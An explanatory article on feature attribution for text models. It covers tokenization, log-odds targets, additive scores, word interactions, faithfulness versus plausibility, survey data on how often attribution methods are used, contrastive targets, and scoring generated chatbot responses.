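# Feature attribution in natural language processing: explaining a model's output by scoring its words and tokens

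## What a feature attribution of a text is

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score that represents how much it contributed to that output. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, the input is a text and its parts are usually words. If a classifier labels a film review as negative, an attribution might give "dull" a large negative score, "long" a small one and "the" a score of roughly zero. Software often displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colours behind the words that scored higher.

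Feature attribution was less necessary for older NLP systems. People could inspect rules, decision trees and logistic regression models, as Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*. Neural networks predict better, but nobody can see from their millions or billions of weights why a particular review was classified as negative.

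### From a text to a probability

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which the language model handles as single items. A token is either a whole word or part of a word, called a subword. The most common way to draw up the list of possible tokens is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their NLP textbook, using the toy corpus "set new new renew reset renew". The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the two neighbours that occur together most often ("n" and "e") into a new token, then counts again. The second merge produces "new", and two merges later the list contains the prefix "re".

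Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges, and their vocabularies vary in size. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most English words become one token, usually with the preceding space attached, but some words are split in unexpected ways. Jurafsky and Martin found that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "Anyhow" into two tokens at the start of a sentence but keeps "anyhow" as one token in the middle. It also divided a 16-word Spanish sentence into 33 tokens, splitting *hondo* ("deep") into "h" and "ondo". An attribution method that works token by token will give "h" its own score.

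The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of this matrix for Pythia-70m, a small language model, as 50,304 rows of 512 numbers. The network's layers transform the vectors and mix information between positions, so after a few layers the vector at "good" can also depend on the "not" in front of it. A second matrix then converts the final vector into one raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Token i gets the probability e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

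A classifier's last step is much the same, but with a few classes in place of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, treat next-word prediction as classification with one class per word. When there are only two classes, such as positive and negative, a single score z is enough, and the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into the probability of "positive". Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), which is the log-odds of "positive". Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to 0.88 and log-odds of 4 to 0.98. The same step in log-odds changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1, which is one reason to explain the log-odds instead of the probability.

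### One score for each unit

The simplest sentiment classifier is a weighted sum, so its attribution needs no extra computation. Jurafsky and Martin describe a review by six engineered features, which are input variables that a person defined before training. One feature counts words from a list of positive words and has a weight of 2.5, and another counts negative words and has a weight of −5. Their sample review contains three positive words and two negative ones, so the first feature adds 7.5 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 10. With the other four features and a constant of 0.1, the log-odds total 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The six products of weight and feature value, including 7.5 and −10, are already a feature attribution, measured against an input in which every feature is zero.

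A feature attribution takes an input and one chosen output and returns a list of numbers, one per unit. A unit is any piece of the input that receives one score, such as a token, word, phrase, sentence or engineered feature. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the list for a text of n tokens as (a₁, …, aₙ). The chosen output must be a single number, called the target, such as the log-odds of "positive". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, stress that such an explanation covers only one class at a time, so scores for "positive" don't explain the output for "neutral".

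Most methods aim for more than a ranking. They want the scores to add up, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this aim its standard form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that unit's score, and φ₀ is the value when every unit is absent. An explanation of this form is called additive. The scores of all units should sum to the difference between the target for the actual text and the target for a baseline, an input that stands for "no information". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this sum rule the closest thing the field has to a shared goal.

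An attribution is a local explanation, meaning it concerns one output for one text. A global explanation, such as a list of all the weights of a linear model, describes the model's behaviour across inputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that a feature that matters greatly to the model overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, a heavy weight on "awful" does not help explain the model's output for a review that lacks the word. NLP research has mostly used local explanations, which Danilevsky and colleagues counted in 46 of the 50 papers in their survey.

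Most attributions of neural networks are also post-hoc, meaning that they are computed by extra operations on a finished model. A built-in explanation comes out of the same calculation as the prediction, as the products in the weighted sum do. A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot make the model less accurate, but its explanation of the model can be wrong. Built-in explanations are not necessarily more reliable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked like any other.

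### The puzzle of "not good"

A sentiment model even smaller than the textbook one might have three features and no constant. The word "good" has a weight of +2, "not" has −0.5, and the two-word sequence "not good" has −3. A sequence of consecutive words used as one feature, such as "not good", is called an n-gram. A small table can show everything the model does with these two words.

| Text | Sum of weights | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
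|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| good | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| not good | 2 − 0.5 − 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The −1.5 can be divided between the two words in more than one way. The +2 belongs to "good" and the −0.5 to "not", but the −3 belongs to neither word alone. If all of it goes to "not", the scores are +2 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". If all of it goes to "good", they are −1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". Both pairs add up to −1.5, as does any division in between, but "good" counts in favour of a positive verdict in the first pair and against it in the second. The model's behaviour doesn't settle which division is right, because adding "good" to an empty text raises the log-odds by 2, while adding it after "not" lowers them by 1.

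The difficulty here is the lack of an agreed comparison, not the opacity of neural networks, since the complete model is in plain view. Sarpong and Commey give an even simpler example, a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, gives each input a score of ½ if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), where the first input is already 1, it gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Neither answer is a mistake. Both divide the credit for raising the output from 0 to 1, but both inputs change from the first baseline and only x₂ changes from the second.

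In a large network nobody can list the features, so the methods have to obtain their scores indirectly. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace parts of the text and record how the target changes. Gradient methods use derivatives, which measure how fast the target would change if a token's vector shifted very slightly. Relevance propagation passes credit for the output backwards through the network. Its rules keep the total credit constant from layer to layer, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains. Attention-based methods take their scores from the attention weights, which set how strongly the calculation at one position draws on each of the others.

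Each of these methods has a drawback. Perturbation works on almost any model but requires running it many times. Gradient methods can become less effective in large transformers, the type of network behind current language models, according to *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025). Madsen and colleagues found papers that reached opposite conclusions about whether attention explains anything.

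### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that when several methods give different scores for the same text, preferring the one whose heat map looks right confuses the two properties.

To show how useful plausibility alone can be, they invent a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking heat maps would coincide with the correct answers, but the heat maps would contain no information about how the classifier reached those answers. Something similar could happen with "not good". A heat map with a strong colour on "not" will satisfy nearly every reader, even if the classifier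 has only learned to call all two-word reviews negative.

An explanation can seem implausible and still describe the classifier accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME explained one prediction by highlighting the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are an absurd basis for recognising an atheist, but the classifier apparently did rely on them. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier would fail on posts from anywhere else.

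Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. To judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye, people would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. They also think it is futile to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. Most such tests alter the text and check whether the model's output changes as the scores imply.

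The distinction matters more now that chatbots explain their own answers in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train large language models favours plausible self-explanations over faithful ones. Sun adds a separate property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do a concrete task. An explanation can have utility without being faithful, as the punctuation example shows.

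### Two ways in which words are not independent

A heat map with one colour per word rests on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it. It fails for words in two ways, which people often confuse when discussing attribution.

Interaction is the part of a model's response to several units together that is not the sum of its responses to each. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines it for two units as the effect of adding both, minus the effect of adding the first alone, minus the effect of adding the second alone. For "not good", starting from the empty text, that is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 = −3, the weight of the two-word feature. How often "not" and "good" occur together in English does not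 enter the calculation. Negation is the standard example of interaction in language. Jurafsky and Martin note that a handwritten rule that labels a text positive if it contains "love" needs an exception for "don't".

Statistical dependence between words is a property of the language. Some words make others likely in real text, regardless of how a model uses them. Suppose a purely additive model, which has no interactions, gives "recommended" a weight of +2 and every other word a weight of 0, and that in hotel reviews "highly" is followed by "recommended" 80% of the time. For the text "highly recommended", a method that replaces absent words with a blank gives "highly" a score of 0, which matches its weight. A method that fills the gap with words that are likely given the remaining ones gives "highly" part of the credit, because "highly" alone brings the expected log-odds to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

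Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same effect for a linear function of two correlated variables, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If the method ignores the correlation when it fills in the missing variable, the effect of x₁ is β₁ times the distance of x₁ from its mean. If the method accounts for the correlation, the effect also includes a term containing β₂, the weight of the other variable. Some researchers prefer to account for the correlation because it keeps the filled-in texts realistic. Others object that the extra term credits a word for something the model never computed from it.

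Either kind of dependence is enough to make a simple word-by-word account inadequate. Lundberg and Lee observe that the order in which a method adds the features changes their scores if the model is non-linear or if the features are not independent. The two kinds need different remedies. More realistic filler text does not remove the −3 from the "not good" model, and a score for the pair does not determine what score "highly" should get. A pair score can even mislead. Under the rule that accounts for correlations, Fumagalli and colleagues obtain a non-zero interaction term for the linear function, which has no interaction in it.

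## Why feature attribution is used so often, and which questions it suits

Despite these problems, feature attribution became the usual way to explain text models, though how common it appears depends on which papers one counts. Recent counts suggest that researchers are turning to other methods, while people who need an explanation for their own projects mostly still use attribution.

### Counts of published papers

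Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed 50 papers from seven years of the main NLP conferences and sorted them by their main explanation technique. In 29 papers this was feature importance, their name for attribution. In 22 of those, the scores came from the prediction process itself, for instance as attention weights. Another 8 papers relied mainly on a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The two categories overlap, because LIME is counted as a surrogate method but also scores features. Of the 50 papers, 46 explained single predictions, but this is weaker evidence of what researchers prefer, because the survey deliberately left out work on a model's behaviour in general.

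Calderon and Reichart (2024) conducted a much larger survey in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They collected 14,676 papers through Semantic Scholar and gave the titles and abstracts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which kept 2,009 as relevant and labelled each by kind of explanation. One of the two researchers then labelled 100 papers by hand and agreed with Gemini on the kind of explanation in 92% of cases. From 2015 to 2024, attribution accounted for 32.8% of the papers in NLP and 39.0% of those in other fields, such as medicine and the social sciences. These shares exclude LIME and SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed. Those two methods were counted separately and account for another 4.3% of papers in NLP and 9.6% elsewhere.

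For 2023 and 2024, they also compared papers that used large language models (LLMs) with those that did not. They identified the LLM papers by searching abstracts for words like "ChatGPT" and "Llama", because Gemini kept misclassifying BERT, an older and much smaller language model, as an LLM. In the table, natural-language explanations are a model's own written accounts of its output, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal components.

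| Share of papers, 2023–24 | NLP, no LLM | NLP, LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution without LIME and SHAP | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Natural-language explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

With LIME and SHAP included, attribution's share is 43.7% among NLP papers that don't use LLMs and 22.7% among those that do. In other fields, the shares are 59.4% and 28.6%. These figures compare different papers from the same two years, so they don't show researchers switching methods. Attribution's share also fell over time, though less sharply. Without LIME and SHAP, it went from about 45% of NLP papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, by which time two-thirds of the NLP papers used LLMs.

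Newer counts are even lower. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences and 108 more from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main NLP conference. Attribution was the primary subject of 18% of the machine-learning papers and 8.9% of the ACL papers. Of the ACL papers, 26.8% were about mechanistic interpretability and 25.0% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of broader ideas than single words. A paper could count in more than one category.

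The 8.9% is not directly comparable with the earlier 32.8%, because Calderon and Reichart included papers that merely applied a method. A paper that used SHAP to check a hate-speech classifier, for example, would probably not be "primarily about" attribution. The human check was also small, covering only 25 answers, of which 88% matched.

Still, research is clearly moving toward mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 100 papers on the subject in 2025 across three venues, after 3.7-fold growth. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, classified every paper in the proceedings of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy NLP. Explainability was a theme of 5 out of 8 papers in 2021, only 2 in 2025, and 13 out of 41 in 2026. They put the rebound down to mechanistic interpretability, not to a revival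 of post-hoc explanation. ACL made explainability the special theme of its 2026 conference and, in its call for papers (*Main Conference*), asked for work on the internal workings of models.

### What people use in their own projects

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project, on text or other data. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 11.8% mechanistic interpretability. Most respondents were academics, so differences between universities and companies don't fully explain the gap between the survey results and the conference counts. One possible explanation is that people keep using a method routinely after it stops being a research topic.

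For text, the best evidence comes from *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 15 of the 94 experts invited. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, and most of the 15 worked in industry. Eight named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. All 15 had used SHAP, LIME or both, on tasks that included matching résumés to jobs and detecting misinformation. Only four said their methods were sufficient for their goals.

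The larger survey was more positive, with 44.1% of respondents saying that explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. The results are compatible, since a tool can help people and still fall short of what they wanted. Both samples are small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer a survey about them.

### Reasons of convenience and reasons of accuracy

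Danilevsky and colleagues found the popularity of attribution unsurprising because features are the building blocks of machine-learning models. Scoring features accurately describes the textbook classifier, which adds up one product per feature, but this reasoning applies poorly to a transformer, whose layers mix information between words. Even in a weighted sum of word counts, the weights can mislead. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several words that usually occur together in hospital discharge letters and jointly predict a disease code. Each word may have a small weight, possibly smaller than that of a less important word.

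Words are also easy to read. Someone who has never heard of a neural network can see that "dull" is coloured red in a heat map, while a neuron's activation would mean nothing to them. But readable words do not guarantee that the scores are correct or that people understand them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and long texts make this harder.

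Ease of computation explains the use of gradients and attention better than it explains the use of SHAP. Most deep-learning software computes derivatives with a single call, and the attention weights already exist once the model has made its prediction. The meta-analysis *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that SHAP and LIME dominate in that field for structured data, while attention is most common for text and genetic sequences. SHAP requires far more computation. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the work of computing exact SHAP scores grows exponentially with the number of features, because it covers every combination of present and absent features. Twenty words have 1,048,576 combinations, so in practice the software estimates the scores. Yet the interviewees named SHAP more often than any other method.

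A score that takes little compute can still be a bad one. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how a sentiment model's attention map might give "the" a heavy weight and "hate" a light one. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Integrated Gradients for consistent explanations of transformer models, and SHAP for targeted analysis rather than routine use.

Access to the model is a more serious consideration. Many commercial models run on the developer's servers, and customers can only send and receive text. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) points out that perturbation methods still work in this setting, but customers cannot obtain gradients or attention weights. This is a matter of necessity rather than convenience, but it does not explain why attribution dominated. Calderon and Reichart found that only 15.4% of NLP papers and 19.9% of papers in other fields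 used methods that need no access to the model's internals. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because they classed LIME and SHAP papers as needing access whenever Gemini could not tell. People without access to the weights can also edit a text by hand or ask a chatbot to explain itself, so they are not limited to attribution.

Ease of use is the best-supported explanation for why feature attribution is used so often. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their method, 52.9% said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% that it was popular, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Six of nine further respondents, who used only inherently interpretable models, gave rigorous research as a reason. Attribution also has plenty of ready-made software. Besides the LIME and SHAP packages, *Interpreto* (2025) lists Captum, a general library, and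 Inseq and Ferret, which are built for language, while the mechanistic packages mainly serve specialists. The packages are not always easy to use, and some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody maintained them.

The spread of natural-language explanations fits the same pattern, since typing a request for an explanation is easier than installing a package. Outside NLP, almost half of the papers involving LLMs rely on them. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption worrying because researchers are still debating how reliable such explanations are.

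Attribution also suited the tasks people had. Most of the projects in the interviews were classification tasks. A classifier makes one decision among a few classes, which gives attribution an obvious number to explain, while a chatbot's answer is a long series of decisions. Palikhe and colleagues consider attribution particularly well suited to models like BERT, which read a text in both directions and often serve as classifiers, and difficult to apply directly to LLMs. This fit with classification probably explains part of attribution's smaller share in LLM papers, along with the computation needed to run a large model many times.

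Even when feature attribution suits the task, a particular set of scores can be wrong, and some users don't check. In the survey of 34 respondents, 8.8% had not checked their explanations and weren't sure they were correct. Another 14.7% also hadn't checked, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs.

### Choosing between attribution and other explanations

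Mohammadi and colleagues found no clear guidance on which method to use in which situation. The choice depends largely on what somebody wants to know. Here are four questions about a classifier that labelled a review containing "not good" as negative, each with a kind of explanation that suits it.

| Question | Kind of explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in this review mattered for the label? | Feature attribution | Inputs and outputs; gradient methods also need the weights |
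| What is the smallest edit that would make the label positive? | Counterfactual example | Inputs and outputs |
| How does the model treat negation in general? | Diagnostic set, a collection of test sentences | Inputs and outputs |
| Which parts of the network respond to "not"? | Mechanistic interpretability | The weights and internal activations |

Attribution suits people who want to understand a single decision. One of the interviewees found it helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. It also suits developers looking for words that shouldn't affect the output, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. The kind of explanation needed varies by field. Calderon and Reichart found that 66.5% of healthcare papers explained individual predictions, which is what patients and therapists want to understand, while 75% of neuroscience papers looked for general patterns.

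Readers cannot tell from the scores which smallest edit would change the label, even when the text has only two words. In the "not good" model, removing "not" leaves "good", with log-odds of +2, and the label becomes positive. Removing "good" leaves "not", with log-odds of −0.5, and the label stays negative. Yet one valid division of the model's −1.5 for "not good" gave −1 to "good" and −0.5 to "not", which might lead a reader to remove "good" instead. A counterfactual example would show the edit directly, because it pairs an edited text with the model's new output.

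The scores also do not show what rule the model follows. A score of −3.5 for "not" in "not good" does not show whether the model would also reverse the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". A diagnostic set of negated sentences tests this. To measure the effect of a broader property, such as the writer's gender, researchers can change that property in many texts, keep everything else as constant as possible and average the change in output.

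Probing, unlike feature attribution, tests what information a model's internal vectors contain. Researchers train a small classifier on the vectors to see whether it can recover, say, each word's part of speech. If it succeeds, the information is in the vectors, but the model may not use it for its prediction.

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which internal parts produced its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) traces this line of research back to earlier methods for identifying which parts of the input or representation influenced the output. Researchers in this field alter neurons or connections and observe the effects on later layers and on the output. In the small sentiment model, the part that matters is easy to find because it is a single weight of −3 on the feature "not good". Another model could produce the same log-odds for all four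 texts without any such feature, and a perturbation method that compared only those four outputs would give both models identical scores.

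## Choosing which output to explain

Before a method can score the words of a text, someone has to choose the target, the single number the scores will explain. A classifier has several possible targets, and a chatbot's answer has many more. Changing the target can change which words score highest, even when the text, model and attribution method stay the same.

### Probability or log-odds

For "not good", the choice makes little difference. On either scale, removing "not" has about three and a half times the effect of removing "good".

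When a model is nearly certain, a large change in log-odds can produce only a small change in probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a hospital note with two separate signs that a patient needs immediate care. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds of "immediate" from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. That drop of 0.046 would make the sign seem barely important. In a less certain case, the same loss of 1.7 in log-odds could lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

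Explaining a probability can produce an interaction between words that is absent from the model's log-odds. Suppose an additive model adds 2 to the log-odds for each of two words. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The effect of both words minus their separate effects is 0.48 − 0.38 − 0.38 = −0.28 in probability, but 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 in log-odds. This is one reason why *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which fits a linear model to the effects of removing text, first converts probabilities to log-odds. Log-odds also suit a linear model because they can take any value, as its output can, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

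Gradient methods have a similar problem: the gradient of a token's log-probability nearly vanishes when the model predicts that token very confidently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs back to training data, calculates the size of this effect for language models. If a token's raw score, or logit, rises slightly, the logarithm of its probability p rises by only 1 − p times as much, which is a hundredth at p = 0.99. The log-odds rise by the same amount as the logit, however confident the model is.

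Delaunay tested how much the scale matters for decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Each model's instructions were to label a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When any one of three code words was enough, SHAP found all three with either log-odds or probabilities. But scores for pairs of words, which should show that one code word can substitute for another, recovered the rule in 25 of 28 cases with log-odds and only 16 with probabilities.

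When the rule required two code words together, probabilities recovered it every time, while log-odds recovered it 92% of the time. Log-odds magnify tiny differences between probabilities near 0. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the log-odds by 2.3, more than the medical sign contributed in the hospital note. Delaunay limits this effect by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

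Log-odds are therefore the better default for finding what evidence a confident classifier responded to. Someone who only cares whether the probability stays above 0.9 should explain the probability instead, and to them a drop of 0.046 is small.

### Why this word rather than that one

With two classes, the log-odds of one class equal its logit minus the other's, so they already measure a preference between two options. With more classes, the log-odds compare one class with all the others combined, while a contrastive target compares it with a single alternative. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, used this idea to find which label a feature helped a text classifier choose, and over which alternative. In "not good", for instance, "not" might help a lot in separating "negative" from "positive" but little in separating "negative"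 from "neutral".

The choice of alternative matters more for a language model, which selects from tens of thousands of tokens. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary scores were often highest for the last word, "from", because the verb after it must end in "-ing", as "crying" and "walking" also do. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" scored highest, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

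For a method that removes words, their contrastive score for word i is

[q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

where x is the text, t the predicted token, f the alternative, and q the model's output for a token, such as its logit. Suppose that removing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each. Its contrastive score is 0. If removing "dog" lowers them by 3 and 1, "dog" scores 2. Gradient methods do the same thing by differentiating q(t | x) − q(f | x).

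Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should highlight it. Contrastive scores identified these deciding words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. In most cases, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

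They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When the scores came from removing words, accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. These gains are small, and choosing between two words is the task that contrastive scores address. The students' opinions differed more, as they found 64.9% of the contrastive removal scores useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary ones.

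More recent work applies contrastive targets to mistakes on standard benchmarks. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the logit of a correct token from the logit of the first wrong token in a model's answer. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a comma a higher logit than "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not lower the comma's logit relative to that of "and" in this model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version.

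This approach needs a clear pair of tokens, and most failures don't have one. Tan and colleagues accepted a pair only if replacing the wrong token corrected the answer and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1. In mathematics, 40.7% of failures met both conditions, compared with 17.0% on long agent tasks and about 20% each in coding and instruction following. Word scores alone revealed the problem in most of these cases, except in mathematics, where many errors stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the network's layers. The words in a prompt are unlikely to explain an arithmetic error, such as when one model wrote "0" instead of "1" after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4".

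### Targets for generated text

A chatbot asked whether the review "not good" is positive or negative might reply "The review is negative, because…". Researchers can explain the model's score for the token "negative", the difference between its scores for "negative" and "positive", or the whole reply. These options require different kinds of access to the model.

| Target | What the scores explain | What it requires |
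|---|---|---|
| Logit of the next token | The model's support for one token | Logits |
| Log-probability of a fixed response | How likely the model is to write that exact response | Probabilities of its tokens |
| Similarity between responses | How much the response changes when parts of the prompt are missing | Generated text only |

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

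log p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Researchers remove part of the prompt x and recalculate this sum for the original response, rather than letting the model write a new one. This gives one number for the whole response, but the number depends on wording as well as content, so a sentence can score highly merely because the response copies its phrasing. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that its own method beat simple string matching when the measure was logical entailment, but string matching did better under log-likelihood, which rewards verbatim phrasing.

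Even for a single token, explaining the logit, log-probability or probability can give different scores. For example, a prompt word that raised every token's logit equally would affect the logit but not the probabilities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to the answers that OLMoE, a small language model, gave to 120 questions. The rank correlation between prompt-token scores (1 means identical rankings) was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients scores on this model often did not add up to the total they should.

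Researchers also have to decide which text can receive a score. Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". In Nguyen's experiment, the model's earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the user's question received 25%. When Nguyen excluded the generated tokens from scoring but left them in the input, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

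Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading high scores on generated text as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. Suppose a summary contains a false statement, and most of the score falls on the words the model wrote just before it. A developer might conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. To find out whether the document contributed, the developer would need to keep the summary fixed and score only the document.

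Diffusion language models fill in a partly masked text over several rounds rather than generating it from left to right, so they have no natural next token to explain. Researchers can instead ask which words of the prompt led to the answer "Paris", or which round committed the model to "Paris" over another capital.

The logit of one token is also a poor target when many continuations would be equally good. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, therefore offer three targets for gradient methods:

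- Semantic Scope explains the logit of one token. In an example about a person's politics, "Columbia" had a strong influence on the prediction "liberal", and "the South" on "conservative".
- Fisher Scope explains the probabilities of all tokens together. When a Llama model translated a line of Dante with no word-for-word English equivalent, its most likely next tokens each began a different phrasing, so explaining only one of them would have been arbitrary.
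- Temperature Scope explains how certain the model is. When a model continues a series of numbers, this target shows which earlier numbers most affect the spread of its predictions.

For Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues find the direction in which a small change to the model's final vector would alter the probabilities most, then measure how strongly each input token can push the vector that way. Differentiating the distance between the old and new probabilities would not work, because that distance is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Temperature Scope uses the vector's length as its target, because lengthening the vector multiplies all logits by the same factor and concentrates the probability on the leading tokens. All three methods give only the size of a token's influence, not whether it raised or lowered the target.

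### When the response is random

When a chatbot returns only text, similarity between responses may be the only usable target. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini for the most likely disease given a list of symptoms, then removed symptoms and asked again. It used a separate language model to turn both answers into vectors. The target was the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This measures how much the answer changed but not in what way, and it can miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning.

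Chatbots also usually choose tokens partly at random, so one prompt can produce several answers. This is a problem for Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all the sets of other units it could join. Shapley values normally guarantee the sum rule, with the empty input as the baseline.

With two symptoms, "fever" and "cough", each one's score is the average of its effect when added to an empty list and its effect when added to the other symptom. In the sum of the two scores, half the value for "fever" alone is added once and subtracted once, so it should cancel. But if the program asks the chatbot about "fever" alone twice and gets similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is off by 0.1.

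Saving the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the guaranteed sum and reduces the number of calls. Naudot and colleagues proved that this also guarantees equal scores for units with identical effects and a score of zero for any unit that never changes the value. They warn that reusing answers can make the chatbot look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition gives steadier scores but does not restore the guaranteed sum.

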